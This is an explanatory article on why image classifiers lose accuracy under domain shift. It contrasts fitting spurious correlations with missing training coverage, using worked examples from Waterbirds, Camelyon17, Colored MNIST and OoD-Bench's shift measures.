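# Why image classifiers fail under domain shift: fitting biased data versus lacking data

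## Image classifiers, domains and two explanations for failure

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Most current classifiers are neural networks that engineers fit to a training set, a large collection of images labeled by people. A classifier can be right about nearly every new image from the same source as its training set and still do badly on images from another hospital or camera, or in another visual style. Researchers call each source or condition of images a domain. A domain shift is a difference between the distributions of training and test images.

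The lost accuracy has two main explanations. In bias-fitting, the classifier learned to rely on a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the test domain. In under-coverage, the training data contain too few images, or none, of a kind that occurs in the test domain. The right repair depends on the cause, but either one can produce a low score in the new domain.

### What training minimizes

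A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training consists of choosing them. The standard principle for the choice is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, starts from inputs x that come from a fixed but unknown distribution, with a correct answer y for each. The goal is a low expected loss over that whole distribution. Nobody can compute this quantity, because nobody knows the distribution, so ERM puts the average over the n training examples in its place:

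E(w) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w))

Here f(xᵢ, w) is the classifier's answer to image i under weights w, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. If L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, E(w) is the error rate on the training set.

In Vapnik's theory, a low training error implies a low expected error roughly when there are many training examples relative to the classifier's flexibility. Engineers also check the expected error directly by setting aside a random part of the collection and testing the classifier on it. Both methods apply only to images from the distribution that produced the training set.

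A toy experiment makes the gap concrete. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Held-out pictures with the same layout cannot tell these rules apart, because all three score well on them. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had been using location. (A convolutional network, the usual design for images, could not have learned that particular rule. The experiment shows that the problem is possible, and says little about how common it is.)

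### Cats indoors, dogs outdoors

A core feature is a property of the image that determines the label in every domain, such as an animal's shape. A spurious feature predicts the label only in some domains. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) give the example of a collection of pet photographs in which 90% of the cats appear indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, which makes the setting a spurious feature. If cats and dogs are equally common, a rule that labels indoor images "cat" and outdoor images "dog" is right for 90% of the training images, even though it ignores the animal. A rule based on shape could do better, so there is no reason to expect a trained network to rely on the setting alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues claim only that it would likely rely on the setting at least in part.

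Suppose the test photographs reverse the pairing, so that 90% of the cats are outdoors and 90% of the dogs are indoors. Neither combination is new, since the training set already had a small number of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. Yet the accuracy of the rule "indoors means cat" drops from 90% to 10%. A classifier that uses both the animal and the setting will also lose some accuracy, mostly on photographs where the two suggest different labels.

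If the test photographs keep the original pairing of animal and setting but are taken at night, the setting predicts the animal exactly as well as before. But the training set contained only daytime pictures, and nothing in it constrained how the classifier responds to dark fur against a dark lawn. A network trained from scratch on those pictures may have learned features that depend on the lighting, and it can fail for that reason alone.

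The two explanations differ on what additional data would help. Suppose a training set has 450 photographs of cats indoors, 50 of cats outdoors, 450 of dogs outdoors and 50 of dogs indoors. If the classifier fails because it fits this bias, adding photographs in the same proportions would leave the setting just as predictive of the animal. More outdoor cats and indoor dogs would help, even though the set already contains both. A curator could also try keeping only 50 photographs from each group, so that the setting no longer predicts the animal. If the classifier fails at night because it was trained only on daytime photographs, rebalancing them would not supply the missing images. It needs night photographs, or pre-training that included dark images. Pre-training means training on a large general dataset before training on the task's own data.

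The two explanations are harder to separate in practice. A collection of 100,000 photographs in the same proportions would have 5,000 outdoor cats instead of 50, which may be enough for the network to learn what a cat looks like on grass. Geirhos and colleagues argue that datasets orders of magnitude larger still contain plenty of misleading regularities. That is surely right, but it doesn't establish how much a network trained on so many counterexamples would rely on them. Rarity also fits both definitions, because having only 50 outdoor cats in 1,000 photographs means that cats are strongly correlated with indoor settings and that the network has few examples of outdoor cats.

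### Other things called "bias"

In "bias-fitting", "bias" means the ways a collection of images differs from the world where people will use the classifier. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) is devoted to sorting the word's many meanings in this field, three of which are easy to confuse with this one.

Social prejudice is the most familiar meaning of "bias". In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) distinguish it from dataset bias using the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the visual world. The two can occur together, for instance when a face dataset contains few people from some group.

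*How to Shift Bias* defines bias in the statistical sense, as the difference between an estimator's expected value and the quantity it estimates. In this sense, accuracy on a random held-out sample is an unbiased estimate of accuracy in the training domain, no matter how many of the cats are indoors.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that leads a learning method to one rule when the data would allow several. Every method has some. Unlike dataset bias, it is a property of the learner. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow y = x², where the fit stays poor no matter how much data is added. Inductive bias affects bias-fitting because it helps determine whether a network uses shape or location when both fit the stars and moons.

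### From "dataset bias" to "shortcut learning"

Much of the modern discussion goes back to *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). They trained a simple classifier to play "Name That Dataset", identifying which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. The classifier could still tell datasets apart when the pictures were cropped to cars. With five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They also trained car classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. Average precision, a score that rewards ranking the true cars above everything else, fell from 53.4% on the dataset a classifier was trained on to 27.5% on the others.

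Their discussion contains both explanations, though they did not separate them. One of their worries was bias-fitting. A boat classifier might respond to the water, since nearly every boat picture has water in it, so they wanted many pictures of empty rivers and lakes. They also described under-coverage, and blamed the dataset for it. They remarked that if a dataset's only cars are race cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will recognize a family sedan from the side.

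A year later Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, treated each dataset as a skewed sample of one common visual world. Their method learned a set of weights shared by all the datasets, plus a correction for each one, and then used only the shared weights on a dataset not used in training. Their practical reason was that combining datasets could make a classifier worse. Car classifiers trained separately on each of four datasets averaged 0.743 in average precision on test images from their own dataset, while one classifier trained on all four together scored 0.699. Khosla and colleagues also used the term "domain shift", which they took from work on adapting a classifier from one domain to another.

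"Shortcut learning" became a common name after a 2020 synthesis by Geirhos and colleagues, who used it to cover several older labels. These included dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They also listed the often-told story of a network that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks, for which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* found many versions and no primary source. They define a shortcut broadly, as a rule that does well on test images from the training distribution and fails on different ones. A cat classifier that fails at night meets that definition even if it never used the setting, so a finding of shortcut learning in this sense does not by itself show which of the two explanations is correct.

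Researchers disagree about how much the newer, much larger datasets still differ in content. Liu and He repeated "Name That Dataset" with three collections of web images and got 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think most of this comes from image resolution, which leaves faint traces even after every picture has been resized. They point out that a network with only 7,000 weights scored 72.4% on the task while human volunteers averaged 45.4%, which would be odd if the task required understanding the pictures. When they grouped images by content, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets at close to chance level. Such a trace harms a cat and dog classifier as a spurious feature only if it also correlates with the label, which success at naming datasets doesn't show. It would correlate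 if, for example, most of the cats came from one website and most of the dogs from another.

### Two ways of scoring a classifier

Average accuracy can hide a failure of either kind. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups defined by the label together with a domain or a spurious feature. The pet example has four groups. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of the indoor cats and outdoor dogs right, but only 60% of the outdoor cats and indoor dogs. On test images with the same group proportions as the training data, its average accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%, while its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

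Real results can look similar. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained by ERM classified every training image correctly, including those 56, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It had fit the rare images without learning a rule that worked on new images of the same kind.

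The gap persists. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports 57.3% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds under ordinary training. Rebalancing the training data raised this to 80.8%, or 85.8% when the true group labels guided the method. Rebalancing adds no new photographs, so a complete lack of suitable images cannot have caused the part of the shortfall that it removed. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires test images from every group, and someone must define the groups beforehand. As *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) notes, a group may be missing from the training data entirely, and then there is nothing to rebalance.

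Effective robustness deals with a different problem, which is that better classifiers tend to do better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one; model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly ahead on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points where A lost 5. To make the comparison fair, they fit a trend β that gives the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with a given standard accuracy, and score each model f by its distance from the trend:

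ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(standard accuracy of f)

If the trend predicts 66% for a model at 80% and 76% for a model at 90%, then A has an effective robustness of 9 percentage points and B has none.

Models often fall close to this trend. Taori and colleagues fit it to 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs. The models' standard accuracy almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later test set that other researchers gathered by the same procedure. However, a model with high effective robustness (ρ) can still be less accurate under shift. Networks trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to their input averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames. Yet among networks of one common design, those with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than those without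 it. They were still above the trend because their standard accuracy had also dropped so much.

The score also requires a trend to measure from. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations across many models and shifts, including ones in satellite images and wildlife photographs, but a weaker one on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. When ordinary models scatter that widely around the line, being a few percentage points above it may mean very little.

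## Telling changed correlations from missing images

Researchers also classify the shift itself by comparing the training and test images. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed measures of two kinds of shift. Correlation shift is a change between training and test data in how a feature present in both relates to the label. Diversity shift occurs when one distribution contains feature values that are absent from the other. Ye and colleagues suspected that methods for coping with domain shift seldom beat ERM because most handle only one kind of shift.

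In simple cases, correlation shift corresponds to bias-fitting and diversity shift to under-coverage. But a classifier can fit a bias and fail because of it even when the measured correlation shift is zero.

### The two formulas

Ye and colleagues set aside the core features, which they assume occur in both distributions and relate to the label in the same way in both. An airplane is an airplane whatever its color, and whether or not it is flying. They divide the values of the remaining features into two sets. S contains the values that occur in only one of the distributions, and T contains the values that occur in both. The two shifts are then:

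D_div(p, q) = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor(p, q) = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Here p is the training distribution, q is the test distribution, and z is a value of the non-core features, such as a particular background. So p(z) and q(z) measure how common that background is in training and in test. The label is y, and p(y | z) is the share of training images with background z that have label y. The symbol Σ adds over the labels, while ∫ adds over all the values in S or T and becomes an ordinary sum if there is a short list of backgrounds. The square root gives little weight to a background that is rare in either distribution. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas were possible.

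Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels, and the background is the only non-core feature:

| Background | Share of training images | Share of test images | Cows among training images | Cows among test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sand | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Snow | 0 | 0.2 | none | 0.5 |

Only snow belongs to S, so the diversity shift is ½ × |0 − 0.2| = 0.10. Grass and sand belong to T. The weight for grass is √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.447. The shares of cows and camels on grass each changed by 0.4, for a total change of 0.8, so grass contributes 0.447 × 0.8, or about 0.358. Sand contributes the same amount. The correlation shift is half the sum of the two, or about 0.36.

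Neither number directly measures a cause of failure. Diversity shift also counts values that occur only in training. For example, if some training photographs showed a beach and no test photographs did, diversity shift would increase, even though the classifier would lack nothing it needs for the test.

The two measures also trade off against each other. If 80% of the test images show snow and 10% each show grass and sand, still with equal numbers of cows and camels on every background, the diversity shift rises to 0.40 and the correlation shift falls from 0.36 to 0.18. But the training set hasn't changed, so a classifier trained on it relies on the background just as much as before. Ye and colleagues observed this trade-off in an experiment with colored digits and noted that it follows from the definitions.

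### Estimating the shifts from images

Real datasets seldom come with a list of their non-core features, so Ye and colleagues train a neural network to find features that differ between the training and test distributions, which they call environments.

The procedure takes equal numbers of images from each environment and trains a network to predict which environment each image came from. One part of the network reduces the image to eight numbers, and a second part makes the prediction from those numbers and the image's label. The label is needed because a feature might be equally common in both environments but occur with different classes. For example, if both environments have the same amount of grass but different animals standing on it, grass alone would not help identify the environment, but grass with the label "camel" would. The procedure also samples every class equally often, since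 otherwise a change in class frequencies would look like a correlation shift.

Each image is now a point in an eight-dimensional space, and the method next estimates the density of these points in each environment. It centers a small bell curve on each point and adds the curves, so the total is high where there are many points and near zero where there are none.

In the last step, the program integrates numerically, using 10,000 points drawn from a density fitted to all the images together. If either environment's density at a point is below 10⁻¹², the point counts toward diversity shift. If both densities are above 5 × 10⁻⁴, it counts toward correlation shift. The program ignores points that meet neither condition. Calculating correlation shift also requires a separate density for each label. The program divides each point's contribution by the fitted density at that point to correct for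 uneven sampling.

The procedure does well on an easy check with Colored MNIST, a set of red or green handwritten digits whose color partly predicts their class. Ye and colleagues kept the training digits fixed and varied the link between color and class in the test digits. As that link approached the one in training, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0.00, while the diversity shift stayed at 0.00. With blue test digits, the estimates were 0.93 for diversity shift and 0.00 for correlation shift.

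The estimates for more realistic images need more caution. For Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 ± 0.80, and 1.07 is already above the theoretical maximum. One run on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, gave 2.68. The estimates also depend on how long the network is trained. One network design gave correlation shifts between 0.16 and 0.77 for Colored MNIST after 500 epochs (passes through the data), and between 0.82 and 0.98 after 4,000. The main estimate for that dataset, from a smaller network, was 0.55.

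Better estimation would not fix another problem, which is that training rewards the network for telling the environments apart by any means. If one feature is enough, such as the color of a hospital's slides, the network can map the two sets of images to regions that don't overlap. T is then almost empty, and the estimated correlation shift is close to zero however much the other correlations changed. Faint traces of image resolution, like those Saleknia and Sabokrou found in web collections, might be enough. This could partly explain why PACS, Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from fixed cameras) all had an estimated correlation shift of 0.00.

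ImageNetV2 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.01 for diversity and 0.49 for correlation. Some of the 0.49 may be noise, because the dataset has only about ten images per class, which is very few for estimating a separate eight-dimensional density for each class.

Even a perfect estimate of a shift's size would not be enough to determine how hard the shift is for a classifier, as Ye and colleagues themselves point out. Terra Incognita and PACS had similar diversity shifts, 0.92 and 0.81, but classifiers trained with ERM correctly classified 42.6% of the test images in Terra Incognita and 81.5% in PACS.

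### Rare values and unseen values

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, use three categories instead of two. They describe each image by its label and a second attribute that should not affect the label, for example a shape and its color. In their test distribution, every combination of the two is equally common. The training distribution can depart from this in three ways:

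- **Spurious correlation:** the attribute and the label go together in training but are independent in the test. Most of the red shapes might be hearts.
- **Low-data drift:** some values of the attribute are much rarer in training than in the test. There might be only a handful of red shapes of any kind.
- **Unseen data shift:** some values never occur in training. This is low-data drift taken to its limit, and Wiles and colleagues also require at least two other values to be present, so that the classifier can learn from them that color doesn't matter.

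The joint distribution of label and attribute is the frequency of each attribute value multiplied by the frequency of each label given that value. Low-data drift and unseen data shift change the attribute frequencies, and spurious correlation changes the label frequencies given the attribute. Any shift in the joint distribution is some combination of these changes. The cows and camels example combines a spurious correlation on grass and sand with a background unseen in training, snow.

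Low-data drift has no real counterpart in the formulas of Ye and colleagues, although they consider the three categories very similar to their own two. Suppose 1% of the training photographs now show snow, half of them with cows. Snow then occurs in both distributions, so it moves from S to T and the diversity shift drops from 0.10 to zero. Snow adds nothing to the correlation shift either, because half of the animals on snow are cows in both training and test. Both measures therefore miss the problem that the classifier has seen very few snowy pictures, while one test image in five shows snow. Under-coverage includes such rare kinds of image, so it is closer to low-data drift than to diversity shift.

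Wiles and colleagues produced all three shifts from one dataset, Camelyon17. For the correlated shift, they took nearly all the training images with one label from three hospitals and nearly all those with the other label from the remaining two. For low-data drift, they kept only a few images from certain hospitals, and for unseen data they held those hospitals out entirely. In the correlated version, they always included at least one image that broke the pattern. A perfect correlation would also be a case of missing images, and the task would be ill defined because the training set would fit "find the tumor" and "identify the hospital group" equally well.

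### Where the distinction blurs

If every test photograph in the cow and camel example shows snow, no background occurs in both distributions, so the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. The training set still has 90% of its cows on grass and 90% of its camels on sand. A classifier that learned to use the background may treat snow as pale sand and label the cows "camel". This error depends on both the classifier's reliance on the background and the lack of snow in the training images. A classifier that used only the animal's shape would not make the error if it could recognize that shape against snow, and a classifier trained on plenty of cows and camels on snow probably would not make it either. The correlation shift does not reflect the reliance on the background because its formula covers only backgrounds that occur in both distributions.

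In the opposite case, every test background appears in training, but the combinations of background and class are new. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses an image generator to make pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the easiest version of one of its tests, nearly all the training bulldogs are in a desert and the rest are on a beach. The test bulldogs are all on dirt, where the training set has only labradors. The other breeds switch backgrounds in a similar way. If the background is the only non-core feature and the two parts of the training set are the same size, the formulas give a correlation shift of about 0.96. The diversity shift is only 0.04, all from the beaches, which are missing from the test.

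By these numbers, the shift is almost entirely a change in correlation. But the training set contains no bulldogs on dirt, and reweighting its images cannot produce one. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. A shift is in-support if every test image could have come from the training distribution, and out-of-support otherwise. Here, every test background is within the training support, but every test combination of breed and background is outside it.

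A narrower definition avoids some of these mixed cases. In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) use the term correlation shift only when the class frequencies and the distribution of images for any given label and spurious attribute stay the same between training and test. Only the frequency with which each attribute accompanies each label can change. Pet photographs in which the cats have moved outdoors fit this definition if the outdoor cats in the test look like those in training, but tumor images from a new hospital don't fit if the tumors look different under its microscope. To estimate how much a model depends on the attribute, Yi and colleagues also assume that every combination of label and attribute occurs somewhere in training, which excludes the bulldogs on dirt.

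### The disputed case of Camelyon17

Camelyon17 consists of small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to decide whether a patch contains breast cancer. The commonly used version has about 450,000 patches from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth supplies images for choosing between models, and the fifth is the test. The test hospital was chosen for its distinct staining and visual style, according to *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025). In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained ordinary classifiers from scratch and got 95.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and 78.3% at the test hospital.

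Researchers describe this shift in different ways. Ye and colleagues put it in the diversity group, based on the estimate of 1.07. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, call stain color a spurious feature that correlates with the label in the training set. Li and colleagues class the dataset as domain shift, in contrast to datasets where the main problem is a misleading correlation, but also name artifacts of staining and sample collection as spurious features that may lower accuracy.

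Stain color can help a classifier predict the label, even though knowing the hospital can't. This version, described in *WILDS* (2020), has equal numbers of tumor and normal patches from each hospital. But Gao and colleagues plotted the colors of tumor and normal patches separately for the training hospitals and found that the averages differ, so a classifier can get some of the training labels right with a simple color threshold.

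Gao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why having few domains can create such correlations, which the classifier then fits. In their model, every domain has some attributes that help to predict the label everywhere, such as how advanced its patients' cancers are, and others that do not, such as its stain. The two kinds of attribute are independent across all possible hospitals, but they can easily be correlated by chance in a sample of three. Nearly half of the patients at one of the three training hospitals had later-stage cancer, while most patients at the other two had an earlier stage. If that one hospital also used a darker stain, dark color would be correlated with advanced disease in the training set. Adding patches from many more hospitals would remove this correlation, but adding a million more from the same three would not.

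So the descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A diversity shift means that the test hospital's images have feature values that the training images lack, while "spurious" describes how the stain relates to the label. If the new hospital's colors lie outside the training range, the correlation formula leaves them out, so a value of 0.00 is not evidence that classifiers ignored stain color.

Gao and colleagues showed that color matters a great deal. When they randomly altered the stain colors of the training patches, accuracy at the test hospital reached 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative. But the altered patches both weaken the link between color and tumor and expose the classifier to colors that the three hospitals never produced. Either effect could account for the gain, so the experiment doesn't settle the dispute.

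### Causes that are neither

Accuracy can drop from causes other than misleading features or missing kinds of image. Ye and colleagues exclude two of these causes by assuming that the class frequencies and the labeling rule are the same in training and test.

A change in class frequencies can lower average accuracy on its own. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of normal patches and 80% of tumor patches. If 10% of the patches contain tumors, its average accuracy is 96.2%. At a hospital where half of the patches contain tumors, its average accuracy is 89.0%, even though its accuracy on each class is the same. Camelyon17 has equal numbers of tumor and normal patches, so this effect can't explain a drop in accuracy there.

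The test images may also be harder, for example because they are blurry or the animals are far from the camera. Gao and colleagues checked for this in a dataset of bird calls, which their classifier receives as pictures of the sound. A classifier trained on clips from the original microphones was right on 44.6% of the clips from new microphones. One trained on 365 clips from the new microphones was right on 84.4% of the held-out ones, so most of the errors were avoidable. Difficulty may still have played some part. On a score that weights each species equally, the classifier trained on the new microphones got 51.9, while the original one had scored 70.8 on its own microphones. The small number of training clips could also explain this gap.

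Finally, the labels can change meaning. In Camelyon17, a patch counts as "tumor" if even one pixel in its central region shows tumor tissue. A hospital that required tumor in half of that region would label some identical patches "normal", and a classifier that had learned the original rule perfectly would get them wrong. Wiles and colleagues treat random labeling errors as a separate condition that can accompany any of their three shifts. Errors in the test labels lower the measured accuracy even if the classifier is right about every image.

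## How training comes to rely on features that do not transfer

A misleading correlation in the training data does harm only if the classifier learns to use it. Several mechanisms can cause this, and more than one can operate in the same network.

### When the spurious feature is the better guide

In the simplest case, the core feature predicts the label only part of the time and the spurious feature does better. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST to create this situation on purpose. It starts from MNIST, a standard set of grayscale handwritten digits, and the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) spells out the recipe:

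1. Give each image the label "low" (0–4) or "high" (5–9).
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, even where it contradicts the digit.
3. Color "high" images red and "low" images green, then swap the color with a fixed probability. This probability is 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

The two training domains have 30,000 images each, and the test domain has 10,000. The digit's shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in all three. Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, or 85% in the pooled data that ERM trains on. In the test domain, color agrees with the label 10% of the time.

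Log-odds show which rule is best for the pooled data. A cue that is right with probability p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), and the log-odds of independent cues add up. They can be added here because the two classes are about equally common and the random flips in steps 2 and 3 are independent. Shape has log-odds of ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.10, and color has ln(0.85 / 0.15), or about 1.73. Color outweighs shape by about 0.6 whenever they disagree, so the best rule gives every image the label that matches its color.

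| Shape and color suggest | Share of training images | Color is right in training | Share of test images | Color is right in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same label | 67.5% | 94.4% | 30% | 25.0% |
| Different labels | 32.5% | 65.4% | 70% | 3.6% |
| All images | 100% | 85% | 100% | 10% |

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for color, and reaches the same result. The ERM predictor is wrong 90% of the time after the color flips, while a rule based on shape alone would be right 75% of the time in every domain.

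Training correctly minimized the average error on the pooled images by relying on color. Telling the classifier which domain an image came from wouldn't help, since color is right 80% of the time even in the domain where it is less reliable. The only sign of the problem in the training data is that color's reliability varies between domains while shape's does not, and ERM does not use this difference. Adding domains with other color frequencies would change the pooled odds, as in the experiments with up to 192 training domains in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, by Wang, Wu and Zhang.

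A weaker spurious feature can still influence the classifier. Suppose color agreed with the label only 70% of the time in training. Its log-odds would be 0.85, less than those of shape, so the most accurate rule would follow shape on every image. But the usual training loss also depends on how accurate the predicted probabilities are. The best probability for the label that shape suggests would be 87.5% when color agrees and 56% when it doesn't, so learning color would still lower the loss. If a digit is badly written, color may then determine the prediction.

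### When the core feature is enough on its own

Log-odds can't be the whole explanation, because in most photographs an animal's shape settles whether it is a cat or a dog. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a Colored MNIST variant in which the digit likewise determines the label, and no labels are flipped. Each digit is paired with a random color, and the pair is more likely to be kept if color and label match. Color again agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three domains, but a rule based on shape is now right for every image.

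So why would a trained classifier use anything else? Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this question with linear classifiers, which add up weighted features to get a score. For cows and camels, the score could be

score = w_c · x_c + w_s · x_s

where x_c measures how cow-like the animal's shape is, and x_s is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A positive score means "cow" and a negative one "camel". The weight w_s is the classifier's reliance on the background. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two ways for it to end up above zero, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

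### Geometric skew

When a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, infinitely many choices of weights will do so. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, approaches the max-margin classifier if it runs long enough with the usual losses. This classifier's boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that give every training cow a score of at least 1 and every training camel at most −1.

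Suppose every cow has x_c = 1 and every camel has x_c = −1. Cows on grass then require w_c + w_s ≥ 1, and cows on sand require w_c − w_s ≥ 1. The camels give the same two conditions. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, so the max-margin classifier ignores the background. This holds even if 99% of the cows are on grass, as long as at least one is on sand.

Real animals are not all equally easy to recognize. A large group of images is more likely than a small one to include a cow that is half hidden or seen from an odd angle. Let the hardest cow on grass have x_c = 0.2, while all of the few cows on sand have x_c = 1 or more, and let the camels mirror the cows. The conditions become:

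- Hardest cow on grass: 0.2w_c + w_s ≥ 1
- Hardest cow on sand: w_c − w_s ≥ 1

Using shape alone would require w_c = 5. Using both features requires only w_c = 1.67 and w_s = 0.67, which have a combined size of √(1.67² + 0.67²), or about 1.8. The max-margin solution is the one with the smaller weights, so it uses both features. The background helps classify the difficult cows on grass, so the shape weight only needs to be large enough for the easy cows on sand.

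After the shift, a difficult cow with x_c = 0.2 stands on sand. Its score is 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier calls it a camel. A classifier that used shape alone would give it a score of 1. The classifier still labels easy cows on sand correctly and gets only those with x_c below 0.4 wrong.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let r be the size of the core weights needed to separate only the minority images (cows on sand and camels on grass), divided by the size needed to separate all the images. In simplified form, their theorem says the spurious weight is between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is close to 0, the spurious weight must be close to 1 or higher, and if r is 1, it must be 0. In the cow example, r is 0.2, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4, and the actual weight is 0.67. They acknowledge that the bounds are loose.

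The theorem assumes that minority images are easier to separate than the whole set. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this by fitting max-margin classifiers to growing samples of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Separating more images required larger weights. They suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult cases, but they report the growth as an observation without explaining it.

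### Statistical skew

In the earlier example of the easy animals, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Gradient descent only approaches that classifier, and does so extremely slowly.

At the first step, every training image has the same loss and so has the same influence on the weights. If a share p of the animals are on their usual background, the step pushes w_c up in proportion to 1, and w_s in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. For p = 0.9 that is 0.8, so the background gets almost as large a push as the animal. Later steps are much smaller because the loss has fallen. For one common loss, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the process exactly, with t as the training time:

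w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

With p = 0.9, the ratio of the background weight w_s to the shape weight w_c is 0.70 at t = 1, 0.26 at t = 100, 0.13 at t = 10,000 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. The ratio falls because the shape weight keeps growing, ever more slowly, while the background weight rises to about 1.10 and levels off. With p = 0.5, the background weight is zero throughout.

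If training stopped at t = 100, the classifier would label all the easy animals correctly on either background. But it would label a cow on sand as a camel if the cow's x_c were below 0.26.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took 30,000 MNIST digits and made two versions of each, one with a spurious signal that matched its label and one with the opposite signal. They trained one network on these 60,000 images and another on the same images plus enough copies of the matching ones to make them outnumber the rest ten to one. Copying images doesn't change the geometry of the data, because no new image lies closer to the boundary. Yet the network trained with the copies lost more accuracy than the first when the experimenters changed the signal. A similar experiment with CIFAR-10 gave the same result, but even the network trained on the balanced set was somewhat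 sensitive to the signal, which neither skew explains.

Showing the model the minority images more often during training corrects the statistical skew but not the geometric one, according to Nagarajan's slides for *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*.

### Colored lines and tinted cats

For a more realistic test, Nagarajan and colleagues drew lines through CIFAR-10 pictures in ten color patterns, one for each class. Half of the training pictures had the pattern of their own class, and the rest had one of the other nine at random. A ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, scored 84.6% on new pictures with patterns assigned the same way, but 72.5% on pictures where the patterns were no longer correlated with the classes. The objects were still visible in the pictures, so the network could have classified them without using the lines.

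They attribute the drop to geometric skew. "Margin" has no clear definition for a deep network, so they measured how far the network's weights moved from their starting values. The weights moved farther when the network had to fit more CIFAR-10 pictures. This is evidence that one part of the mechanism is present, but the network may still have relied on the lines for some other reason, such as their simplicity.

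In two other experiments, the added feature was not correlated with the label. In one, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted about 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, nearly all of them bluish and about 20 greenish, choosing the tint without regard to the animal. Accuracy on greenish test photographs was 58%, a drop of more than 20 percentage points.

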